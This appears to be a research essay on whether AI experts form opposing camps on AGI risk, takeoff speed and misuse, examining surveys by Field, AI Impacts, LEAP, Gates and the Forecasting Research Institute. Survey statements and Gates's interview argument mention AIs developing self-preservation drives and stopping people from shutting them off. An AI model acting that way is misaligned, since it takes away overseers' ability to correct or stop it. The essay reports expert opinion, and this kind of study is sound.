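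Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on objections that AI experts had raised in 42 earlier interviews, and defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The last three columns give each group's average rating.

| Statement | Share who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
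|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or later, may have welfare that we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
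| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found that people who thought future AIs would be mere tools were also more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that humans can always switch off a misbehaving AI. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. People with the opposing "uncontrollable agent" view expect AIs to develop drives of their own and are concerned about catastrophe. Those with the tool view also tended to want AGI sooner.

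None of the nine statements is about takeoff speed, and they could cover misuse only as part of catastrophic risk in general. Therefore, any division Field found is mostly about misalignment.

### Clusters of statements, not of people

Field drew a link between two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. A correlation of 0.25 is modest, since one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. More importantly, the method clusters statements, and people spread along a smooth spectrum would produce the same pattern.

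Suppose that each expert has some overall level of worry about AI, and that these levels follow a bell curve, with most people near the middle. Suppose also that worry has a correlation of 0.5 with each answer, and that the rest of each answer is unrelated noise. Any two answers will then have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, or −0.25 if the statements point in opposite directions. That meets Field's threshold even though there are no camps. To find groups of people, Field would have had to count how many respondents held mostly tool beliefs, mostly agent beliefs or a mix of the two, and the paper has no such count.

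The published percentages show that some respondents held beliefs that Field assigns to opposite worldviews. 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. The two beliefs are compatible, because someone can think that public discussion exaggerates a risk and still want engineers to take it seriously.

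Respondents did not split evenly between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" on any statement. Such a split would give a standard deviation of 2, and the actual figures run from 1.03 to 1.32. A milder split between "agree" and "disagree" remains possible, since it would give a standard deviation of about 1.

Safety researchers look like a separate group in the table, but there were very few of them. Field reports that they made up 9.3% of respondents, with academics at 66.3%, industry staff at 16.3% and others at 8.1%. Those percentages fit whole numbers of people only if 86 respondents stated their occupation, eight of them safety researchers. The safety researchers' nine average ratings are all whole multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from seven people. Since most of the safety researchers came from the same fellowship, their agreement might reflect how it chose its fellows,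 what it taught them, or both. The average ratings of the two largest groups, academics and industry staff, never differed by more than half a point.

### Does scepticism come from unfamiliarity?

Field also asked how well respondents knew some AI safety terms. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. People who knew this term better were somewhat less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (correlation of −0.23). Another was scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people. Of those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others.

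The paper's abstract understates how many of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. It gives the figure as 21%, but that is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well. In the paper's table, 63% had either never heard of the term or had heard of it but knew nothing more. The other 37% knew at least a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than rejecting its premises. Causation could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. Safety researchers also contribute to the correlation, since they know the vocabulary and none of them agreed that we can always turn AIs off. If all seven safety researchers knew the term "scalable oversight", excluding them would raise the 15% to between 20% and 25%. That is still well below 41%, so they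 probably do not account for the whole difference.

Grace and colleagues found a weaker link in a much larger survey, which 2,778 AI researchers took in October 2023. Those who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 9% to human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, while those who had thought little about them gave 5%. This difference is safer to use than the larger one in the paper's appendix, where 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, against 34% of those who had thought little. Another table in that appendix puts the first group's median at 5%, which is impossible if 71% of them answered above 10%. Grace and colleagues also warn that concern may be what leads people to think about the subject.

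### Field's reading trial

If unfamiliarity causes scepticism, explaining the arguments should reduce it. To test this, Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short passages and asked them to rate the nine statements before and after reading it. One passage, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, explained why an AI might pursue the wrong objective. Another came from Bill Joy's essay on the dangers of new technologies, and a third from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes rapid AI progress in the near future. The fourth, used as a baseline, was a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

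Ratings moved slightly towards concern, but Field could not rule out chance, and the choice of passage made little difference. Readers rated Russell's passage the most convincing. Some objected strongly to their passage, and one complained that the writers "extrapolate naively from a graph".

Field takes the small movement as evidence that experts have robust worldviews, but the trial was too small to support that conclusion. Only 87 respondents continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. With a typical standard deviation of 1.2 points, comparing the final ratings of two groups that size would reliably detect only a difference of about a full point or more on the five-point scale, and few people move that far after five minutes of reading. Comparing each person's ratings before and after is more sensitive but could still miss a modest effect.

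Field's two explanations are also in tension, because teaching sceptics the vocabulary won't help much if their worldviews are too firm for a good argument to change. If sceptics hadn't met the arguments, Russell's passage should have persuaded them more than the WIRED article did, so the trial gives a little evidence against the first explanation. It doesn't distinguish the second from an ordinary reluctance to change one's mind after reading a single page.

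### The intelligence-explosion questions

AI Impacts surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, using nearly identical questions. These surveys are better evidence on takeoff because they ask directly about an intelligence explosion. One question presents the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and that this loop could make progress "more than an order of magnitude faster" in under five years. Respondents then estimate how likely the argument is to be "broadly correct".

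AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the answers of the 299 people who were asked this question that year. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the answers from the two earlier rounds.

| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
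| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |

If experts formed two camps, their answers should peak on each side and dip in the middle. In 2023, no answer was more popular than "about even chance". The three answers below 61% each attracted about a quarter of respondents, and only strong confidence in the argument was rare. The 2022 figures have two small peaks, at "unlikely" and "likely", with a five-point dip between them that was gone in 2023. But only 738 people took the 2022 survey. If AI Impacts divided its three intelligence-explosion questions among them as it did in 2023, fewer than 250 people answered this one, and a dip of that size could easily be chance.

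This is the best survey evidence against separate groups on takeoff, but two features of the question weaken it. Some people choose "about even chance" because they have no opinion, so the middle answer overstates the number of moderates. The answer ranges are also wide, so a camp of firm sceptics at 1% could be hidden among people with milder doubts at 19%.

Other respondents answered questions about what would happen after high-level machine intelligence, which AI Impacts defines as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would dramatically accelerate, for example tenfold, within two years of that point, and an 80% chance within thirty. The median chance of machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" was 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. All four medians were the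 same in 2022 and 2023. The 2016 medians were also the same, except that the last was 50%.

Opinions about dates changed much more. Between 2022 and 2023, the aggregate forecast for when high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing moved from 2060 to 2047. If beliefs in short timelines and a fast takeoff went together, such a large change in one should have brought some change in the other. The stable takeoff medians suggest that most researchers treat them as separate questions, although a median can also stay stable when individual changes cancel out.

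### Fear of misuse without a fast takeoff

The 2023 survey also shows that many researchers worry about misuse without expecting an intelligence explosion. Grace and colleagues report that, of the 1,345 people who rated a list of scenarios, 73% thought that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. Of the respondents who were given the intelligence-explosion argument, 47% thought it was unlikely or quite unlikely to be correct.

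AI Impacts assigned the questions to respondents at random, so both figures are estimates for the same population. They add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of researchers combined serious concern about misuse with doubt about an intelligence explosion. The share could be as high as 47%. Derek Thompson's combination of views is therefore common among AI researchers.

These totals do not show whether the two opinions are correlated. If AI Impacts assigned the two questions independently, around 145 people should have answered both, which is enough to detect a correlation of about 0.16 or more. The anonymised answers are public, so anyone could check. Nobody can check for correlations among the three intelligence-explosion questions, because each person received only one of them.

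Many respondents also held both hopes and fears associated with opposite sides of the debate. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

### Who is missing, and what has changed since

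The 2023 AI Impacts survey could have missed a camp. About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts could reach took part, and the share who worked in industry was only 61% as high among respondents as among non-respondents. This matters because staff at leading AI companies are among those most likely to expect fast progress.

A more common complaint is that worried people are more likely to respond and so inflate the estimates of risk. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitations mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of people who started the survey finished it. The median probability of extinction or a similar loss of power was also 5% among people who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of advanced AI. This makes it unlikely that the most worried respondents produced the median, but it doesn't show what experts who weren't invited believe.

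AI Impacts ran its next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the analysis covered 1,580 respondents, and its authors think it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less in the places where the survey finds its respondents. The date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved earlier again, to 2042. The median probability of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power rose from 5% to 10%.

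Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of those answers were 1% or below and a quarter were 25% or above. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything, which is a fair description of the range but doesn't show that there are two sides. In odds, the median answer of 10% is 11 times higher than 1%, while 25% is only 3 times higher than the median, so the answers stretch further towards scepticism than towards alarm. In 2022, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at exactly 0%, though most of them were probably rounding down.

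Policy opinions may have moved since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. In the 2023 survey, about 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions and samples differ, so the change may be smaller than it looks. Someone could also want a slowdown because of misuse, misalignment or lost jobs, without expecting a fast takeoff.

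### Disagreement created by the question

Small changes in a question's wording can make people with the same views look like separate groups. AI Impacts asked half of its 2023 respondents for the years by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. It gave the other half fixed dates and asked for probabilities. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's. Because AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, the two groups should have held the same opinions on average. A chart that combined their answers might show two peaks caused entirely by how the question was asked.

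The gap is even larger when the question is about occupations instead of tasks. In the 2024 round, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they put the 50% date for the automation of every occupation at 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The answers about extinction are also inconsistent. In both 2022 and 2023, the median probability of extinction or a similar loss of power was 5% for AI advances in general, but 10% when the question specified human inability to control AI as the cause. The second outcome is included in the first, so it cannot be more probable.

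These inconsistencies are evidence against a strong version of the camp theory, in which each expert reports a position they have already worked out. Many respondents seem to form an estimate when they see the question, so their answers may change just because the wording does.

### How unsure is each expert?

Two experts who give different best guesses may each regard the other's as quite possible. To measure this, a survey has to ask each person for a range of outcomes as well as a best guess. The Forecasting Research Institute collects both in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel began with 339 experts, including staff of AI companies and policy specialists, and 60 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts.

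The institute combined the experts' forecasts and found that disagreement between experts and uncertainty within each expert each accounted for about half of the total variation. The calculation rests on a standard identity. If every expert gives a range of outcomes with its own average and variance, and all the ranges receive equal weight, then:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of their averages

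An equal split means that experts' best guesses differ from one another about as much as each expert thinks the actual outcome might differ from their own guess. If the best guesses follow a bell curve, those of two randomly chosen experts will typically differ by about one standard deviation of each expert's own uncertainty. Each would then find the other's forecast unsurprising, which fits poorly with the idea of two sides talking past each other.

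But two camps with no internal disagreement could produce the same equal split. Suppose half the experts share one best guess, the other half share another, and the two guesses are two standard deviations of individual uncertainty apart. Each camp's guess is then one standard deviation from the overall average, so the variance between experts equals the variance within each expert's forecast. The combined forecast would not reveal the camps either, because two equal bell curves that far apart merge into a single broad hump. Only a chart of the individual best guesses would show whether there is a gap.

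LEAP's best-known result on the speed of AI progress was initially misreported. Panel members read three scenarios for 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid. In the rapid one, AI outperforms any human software engineer, develops new cancer cures and completes years of research in days or weeks. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. Critics pointed out that the question had instead asked what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that reality most closely matched each scenario. The institute then corrected the wording in its report.

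Two experts could both answer 23% for different reasons. One might think there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel chooses the rapid scenario. The other might be sure that progress will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. The question may also make experts seem to agree more than they do, since even someone certain of rapid progress would expect a few colleagues to describe it differently. Because the scenarios describe what AI can do by 2030, an expert who expects human-level AI in 2040 and a six-month takeoff after that would favour the slow scenario.

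### Capabilities or consequences?

Experts may disagree about what AI will be able to do, or about what would happen as a result. A single forecast combines the two judgments. For example, one expert might give a 60% chance that AI will do nearly all AI research by some date, and a 50% chance that progress would then become ten times faster. Another might give 20% and 15%. If neither expects a tenfold speedup without that kind of AI, their overall probabilities for the speedup are 30% and 3%.

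The tenfold difference is the product of a threefold difference over capabilities and a 3.3-fold difference over consequences, so the two contribute about equally. If the more sceptical expert accepted only the other's view of capabilities, the forecast would rise from 3% to 9%. Accepting only the other's view of consequences would raise it to 10%.

Conditional forecasts, which assume that some other event happens, can separate the two. METR (2025) tried them in a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would accelerate, and how society would change, under several hypothetical conditions. METR wanted to learn where experts disagree most about what measurements of AI's ability to do research imply. Eighteen people are too few to reveal camps, and AI forecasting specialists may differ from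 other AI researchers, but a larger survey could use the same method.

New model releases provide evidence about capabilities every few months. If experts are divided over capabilities, that evidence should bring their views closer together. But better benchmark scores alone would do little to bring Narayanan and Kapoor closer to the *AI 2027* team, since both sides already expect scores to improve.

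## Interviews: workplace, colleagues and the reasons experts give

Surveys rarely record why experts hold their views. An interviewer can ask for reasons, follow up on vague answers and find out what the person's colleagues believe. The most detailed interviews about takeoff are by Field and colleagues, who spoke with 25 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at what the paper calls frontier companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), and four had left such companies. Nine were academics, from doctoral students to professors. Three worked elsewhere in industry and two at non-profits.

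### What most interviewees agreed on

Seventeen of the 25 interviewees described roughly the same path, in which AI would become very good at programming, then take over parts of research under human direction, and eventually run whole projects by itself. They disagreed about when the last stage would come and what would follow it. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from deciding which ideas are worth pursuing, and many of them expected the second to be harder for AI. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

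Twenty interviewees ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, which came up in 18 interviews, was that faster progress would make every other AI risk worse. Only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

These numbers don't show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed to take part. They found seven interviewees through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and eight through conference workshops, including one on models that improve themselves. The other ten came through recommendations and contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers. Someone who thinks the subject is silly is unlikely to have written about it or to spend an hour discussing it. The interviewers looked for dissenters and asked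 people to recommend colleagues who disagreed with them, which helps to collect a wide range of arguments but can't show how common each one is.

### The divide between companies and universities

Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement of existing methods. Academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles that only new ideas could overcome. One doctoral student doubted that language models could come up with ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will.

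Some interviewees held the view more common on the other side. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, while a researcher at a frontier company objected to the "all or nothing" picture of self-improving AI and expected gradual change. The paper's totals imply further overlap. Sixteen interviews included technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, but only 14 interviewees had never worked at a frontier company, so at least two of those who gave such reasons had. All but five interviewees ranked automated AI research among the most severe risks, so at least four of the nine academics did.

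Professors from Berkeley, Oxford and Toronto also worked with staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft on the paper by Chan and colleagues, which argues that an intelligence explosion is possible. Some senior academics therefore share the companies' concern, but we can't judge from the paper how typical they are, because people who sign a joint paper already agree with one another.

With so few interviewees, chance could also produce a noticeable divide. Suppose that six of the seven company researchers and three of the nine academics had seen a clear path. If workplace made no difference to views, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time.

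Field and colleagues' sorting of the answers may have exaggerated the difference. Only the first author identified themes in the transcripts, so nobody checked whether a second reader would find the same ones. For the charts comparing workplaces, the team used Anthropic's model Claude to classify each interviewee's position from the transcript. The example prompt in the paper's appendix includes the interviewee's type of organisation. If Claude has picked up the common belief that companies are confident and academics doubtful, this label might affect how it classifies ambiguous answers. Repeating the classification without the label would be an easy way to test this.

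The totals also contain small discrepancies, which matter more because the groups are small. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies to increasingly keep their most capable research models for internal use. In the main text, half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer to a similar question expected this, and adding the six who gave mixed answers brings the total to only 16. The paper also says that all but one interviewee accepted the possibility of autonomous self-improvement, although it counts two who dismissed recursive self-improvement.

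The interviews don't show whether the two sides form camps. Interviewees also disagreed about "red lines", limits on AI that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers. Almost all supported making companies disclose more. The paper reports these answers separately from those about the path to automation, so readers can't tell whether people who agreed on one question also agreed on the other.

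### Selection, incentives or evidence?

Interviewees generally said that their colleagues thought as they did. What they described is consistent with selection, incentives and unequal access to evidence alike.

| What interviewees reported | If people choose workplaces that suit their beliefs | If incentives shape beliefs | If some people have seen more evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company researchers see a clearer path | Believers took the jobs | Confidence attracts investors | Staff have watched unreleased models improve |
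| Company leaders encourage discussion of self-improving AI | The subject attracts people who already care about it | The subject helps the company to raise money | Leaders have seen reasons to take it seriously |
| Academics rarely discuss it | Those most interested have left | Raising it can cost them reputation or funding | They know less about what new models can do |

In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, former OpenAI researcher Jacob Hilton suggested that one reason "deep believers" might leave universities is that someone who expects AI to take off within two years may not want to spend that time writing academic papers. But people also move for reasons unrelated to their beliefs about takeoff. Companies offer more computing power and, for some staff, access to unreleased models. They also pay far more. The average doctoral student in computer science receives about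 a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. The more people move for these other reasons, the less concentrated believers should be at the companies.

The sceptics' claim that companies exaggerate to please investors has some outside support. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would become than for claims about its downsides. Rules like this affect publications more directly than anonymous interviews, and company researchers sounded confident even when Field and colleagues interviewed them anonymously. Their confidence is therefore probably not just public relations, although people can sincerely come to believe what benefits their employer.

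A professor from China told the interviewers that people there generally doubt an intelligence explosion will come soon, and that Chinese AI companies concentrate on applications that make money. This is some evidence against a simple version of the incentive theory, in which commercial pressure alone produces belief in an explosion, because Chinese companies face that pressure too. But it is one person's impression and may not hold across the country.

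Academics have their own incentives. One professor said that people in universities take a lack of criticism as a sign of ignorance, and interviewees traced this habit partly to decades of failed promises about AI. A company researcher thought that academics feared losing funding if they raised the subject. This culture may be changing, so interviews from 2025 may already be out of date. Transformer quotes Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, who compared academics' old suspicion of AI safety to their wariness of religious recruiters but now calls the field a "super, super hot topic".

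The former company researcher who credited first-hand experience added that people inside the companies remember which sceptical arguments later proved false. METR's study of Anthropic is a rough test of this explanation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected AI to be speeding up progress there substantially. These outsiders therefore moved towards the company view after seeing more evidence, as the explanation predicts. But METR is not a neutral sample of outsiders, because its founder and several of its researchers came from frontier companies.

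Internal evidence does not persuade everyone either. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures on how staff at OpenAI and Google work with AI, and concludes that it can complete much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. Naam and METR looked at different companies and measured different things, so they may both be right. Still, if everyone had access to internal data, they might agree on what has happened but disagree about what it means.

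Access also varies within companies. Transformer reports that some employees have little more access than academics do. These employees should be less confident than colleagues who work with the newest models if evidence is the main cause of the divide, and about equally confident if the main cause is selection or company culture. The published interviews don't separate the two groups.

Interviewees' explanations are more credible when they are inconvenient for their own side, as when company researchers say that believers join the companies, or academics say that universities reward doubt, than when a company researcher calls academics less "clued in" than the public. But even frank people may not know what caused their beliefs. Someone who has gradually adopted a colleague's opinion can sincerely attribute it to a benchmark they read about afterwards. Interviews can therefore suggest explanations,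 but they don't reliably show how much each one matters.

### The four who had left

The four former company researchers had mixed views on how clear the path to automation was. They might seem ideal for separating the explanations, since they had seen company evidence but had since left.

If evidence from inside the companies led everyone to the same conclusion, all four former employees should have seen a clear path. Their disagreement counts slightly against that claim, but they may have worked on different projects, and someone who left in 2022 would not have seen the models of 2025. If a company's incentives had produced their confidence, leaving might have weakened it, but former employees can keep shares, friends and habits of thought. People also leave for reasons connected with their views, for example because the work seems overhyped or dangerous.

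The paper doesn't report what the four believed before they joined, while they worked there or when they left, so their mixed views are compatible with all three explanations. Following people as they change employers would be more informative.

### What would change their minds

In 22 of the 25 interviews, people named milestones or evidence that would show AI research was speeding up or would considerably change their view. By late 2026, AI had passed several of these milestones.

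| Milestone | Suggested by | Reached by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes tasks that take a person 40 hours | Company researcher | Probably, if a program can check the result |
| AI writes 10,000 lines of correct code | Professor | In volume, yes |
| AI does as well as the best people in mathematics and programming contests | Company researcher | Yes, by the time of the interviews |
| Companies keep very advanced models for internal use | Non-profit forecaster | Yes |
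| AI does research almost unaided, such as training a mid-sized model | Non-profit researcher | Partly |
| AI judges research ideas well in areas it was not trained on | Technology company researcher | Partly |
| AI makes AI researchers ten times as productive | Non-profit researcher | Not on public evidence |
| AI finds a much better way to train models | Doctoral student | Not on public evidence |
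| AI becomes about equally good at all subjects | Start-up founder | No |
| People can no longer understand how a model works | Company researcher | Unclear |

The 40-hour milestone refers to METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate. The company researcher guessed that reaching 40 hours would take five more doublings and assumed four months per doubling, which would put the milestone in spring 2027. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as 3 hours for a model released in August 2025 and 12 hours for one released in February 2026. Going from 12 hours to 40 would take about 1.7 doublings, or seven months at the same rate, which would put the milestone in September 2026. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours.

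In November 2026, METR updated its tests, adding much longer tasks and some that require judgement. The update is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which is also its main finding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on judgement than on coding. AI designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI sometimes predicts better than experts which research ideas will succeed, which is why that milestone is partly met.

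They also describe an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop. They report that AI wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026. That must be far more than 10,000 lines, although approved code can still contain mistakes.

The evidence for better training methods is weaker. METR asked six AI models to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from a version that volunteers had already made more than 20 times faster. The best two achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Newer models may do better. METR also estimated that progress at Anthropic was between 1.3 and 3 times as fast as before. A researcher's productivity could rise more than the overall pace of progress, but a tenfold gain would need separate evidence.

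Most of the milestones that AI has clearly passed involve work that is easy to check, while most of the others involve judgement and new ideas. Many interviewees, both optimists and sceptics, had expected AI to master easily checked work before the rest. Its success at coding is therefore weak evidence for either side, though the speed of that success favours those who expected rapid progress. The doctoral student who doubted that AI could produce groundbreaking ideas still expected it to find significantly better training methods within one or two years. If it does, AI will have passed a milestone on the list without contradicting anyone's prediction.

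### Gates's interviews before ChatGPT

An earlier and larger set of interviews found much less of a divide. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, spoke with 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Gates presented two arguments: that highly intelligent systems would not pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that they would have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates found no large difference between academics and industry researchers in how often they accepted both arguments. Industry researchers expected human-level AI somewhat sooner, but the effect was weak.

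Differences among academics were clearer. Those at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments, with a correlation of about 0.37 among 67 people. Gates tested many such relationships without correcting for the number of tests, so some of them probably arose by chance.

Several things could explain why Gates found so little difference between workplaces. "Industry" in 2022 included many companies that were not building the most advanced models. The questions were about misalignment and timelines, and takeoff speed might divide people differently. The divide may also have grown after ChatGPT's release, as the frontier companies hired more people and published less. The two studies don't show which explanation is right, but they suggest that working outside a university is not enough to make someone expect an intelligence explosion.

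Seventeen of Gates's interviewees said they were more worried about people misusing AI than about misaligned AI, although the main questions were not about misuse. Field and colleagues asked mainly about automated research, so their interviews can't show whether companies and universities disagree about misuse.

Gates also asked interviewees whether the conversation had changed their minds. Of the 58 with a recorded answer, 24 said it had, but Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds. A follow-up five to six months later is more informative because 82 of the 86 people contacted replied. Of these, 42 said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it led them to do something new in their work. These answers suggest that many researchers did not have firm opinions in 2022. They are weaker evidence of persuasion, since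 "a lasting effect" could mean anything from a new concern to a new counterargument, and people may want to please a friendly interviewer. Gates also commented that few people had accepted the invitation and that those who did were likely to be friendly.

People who thought human-level AI would never arrive rarely reported changing their minds. But nine of the 30 who said at some point that it would never arrive also gave a date or range of dates in the same conversation. An interviewer who recorded only their first answer would have counted these nine as firm sceptics.

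### A community that extends across workplaces

Groups other than employers could also shape opinion. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that people interested in AI safety form an "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, which they say reinforce one another. For example, a student might join a reading group, choose a career on the community's advice, and then publish research on its forums, where other members read and judge it.

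Ahmed said in Overthink's podcast interview, *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that many members had read the same few books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and that researchers quickly built on one another's forum posts, which were not peer reviewed. Transformer describes a similar closeness in the San Francisco area, where safety researchers often have friends, partners and former colleagues at the AI companies. Opinions can therefore spread between companies, non-profits and universities without anyone changing jobs. Sorting people by employer, as Field and colleagues did, could miss the group that influenced them most. For example, a professor and a company researcher who read the same forum might agree more than two professors in the same department.

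Shared reading and close friendships don't show that a belief is wrong, or even that the group caused it, since people who already worry about AI have good reason to look for others who do. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study other communities in depth, so we can't tell from their work whether sceptics are more independent of their colleagues. Ahmed is a critic of the community, and told Overthink that institutions had fallen for "hype". She did much of this research at Princeton, where Narayanan and Kapoor developed the case for AI as a normal technology. A similar study of that group would be a useful comparison.

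## Experiments in which opposing experts tried to persuade each other

Researchers can check the explanations that people give in interviews by showing each side the other's best arguments and recording whether anyone changes their view. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this twice, in a large tournament in 2022 and in a smaller, more intensive project in 2023. The tournament covered several threats to humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics and AI, while the 2023 project was mainly about the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe. Both addressed takeoff only through supporting questions.

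### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while other accounts reverse the two numbers. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning.

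Because nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to award a prize, the organisers paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster's answers were 2.13% and 0.38%. The experts' extinction estimate was about eight times as high. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds over four months of discussion, even among the most active participants.

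The groups disagreed much less about the near future. Experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. The people most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-term indicators. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate on 38 near-term questions.

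People who gave higher estimates of AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear disasters. Camps could explain this correlation, but so could a general tendency to worry or a habit of giving larger numbers. Estimates of such small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as odds instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower. One of its staff thought the effect would be weaker among the tournament's participants, but nobody has tested that.

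Several participants partly blamed the format. One described hastily written notes, waits of more than a week for feedback, and a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another suspected that strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusual. The experts were also more likely to have attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement with a strong focus on AI risk (42%, compared with 9% of the superforecasters).

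### Do people seek confirmation when nobody can check?

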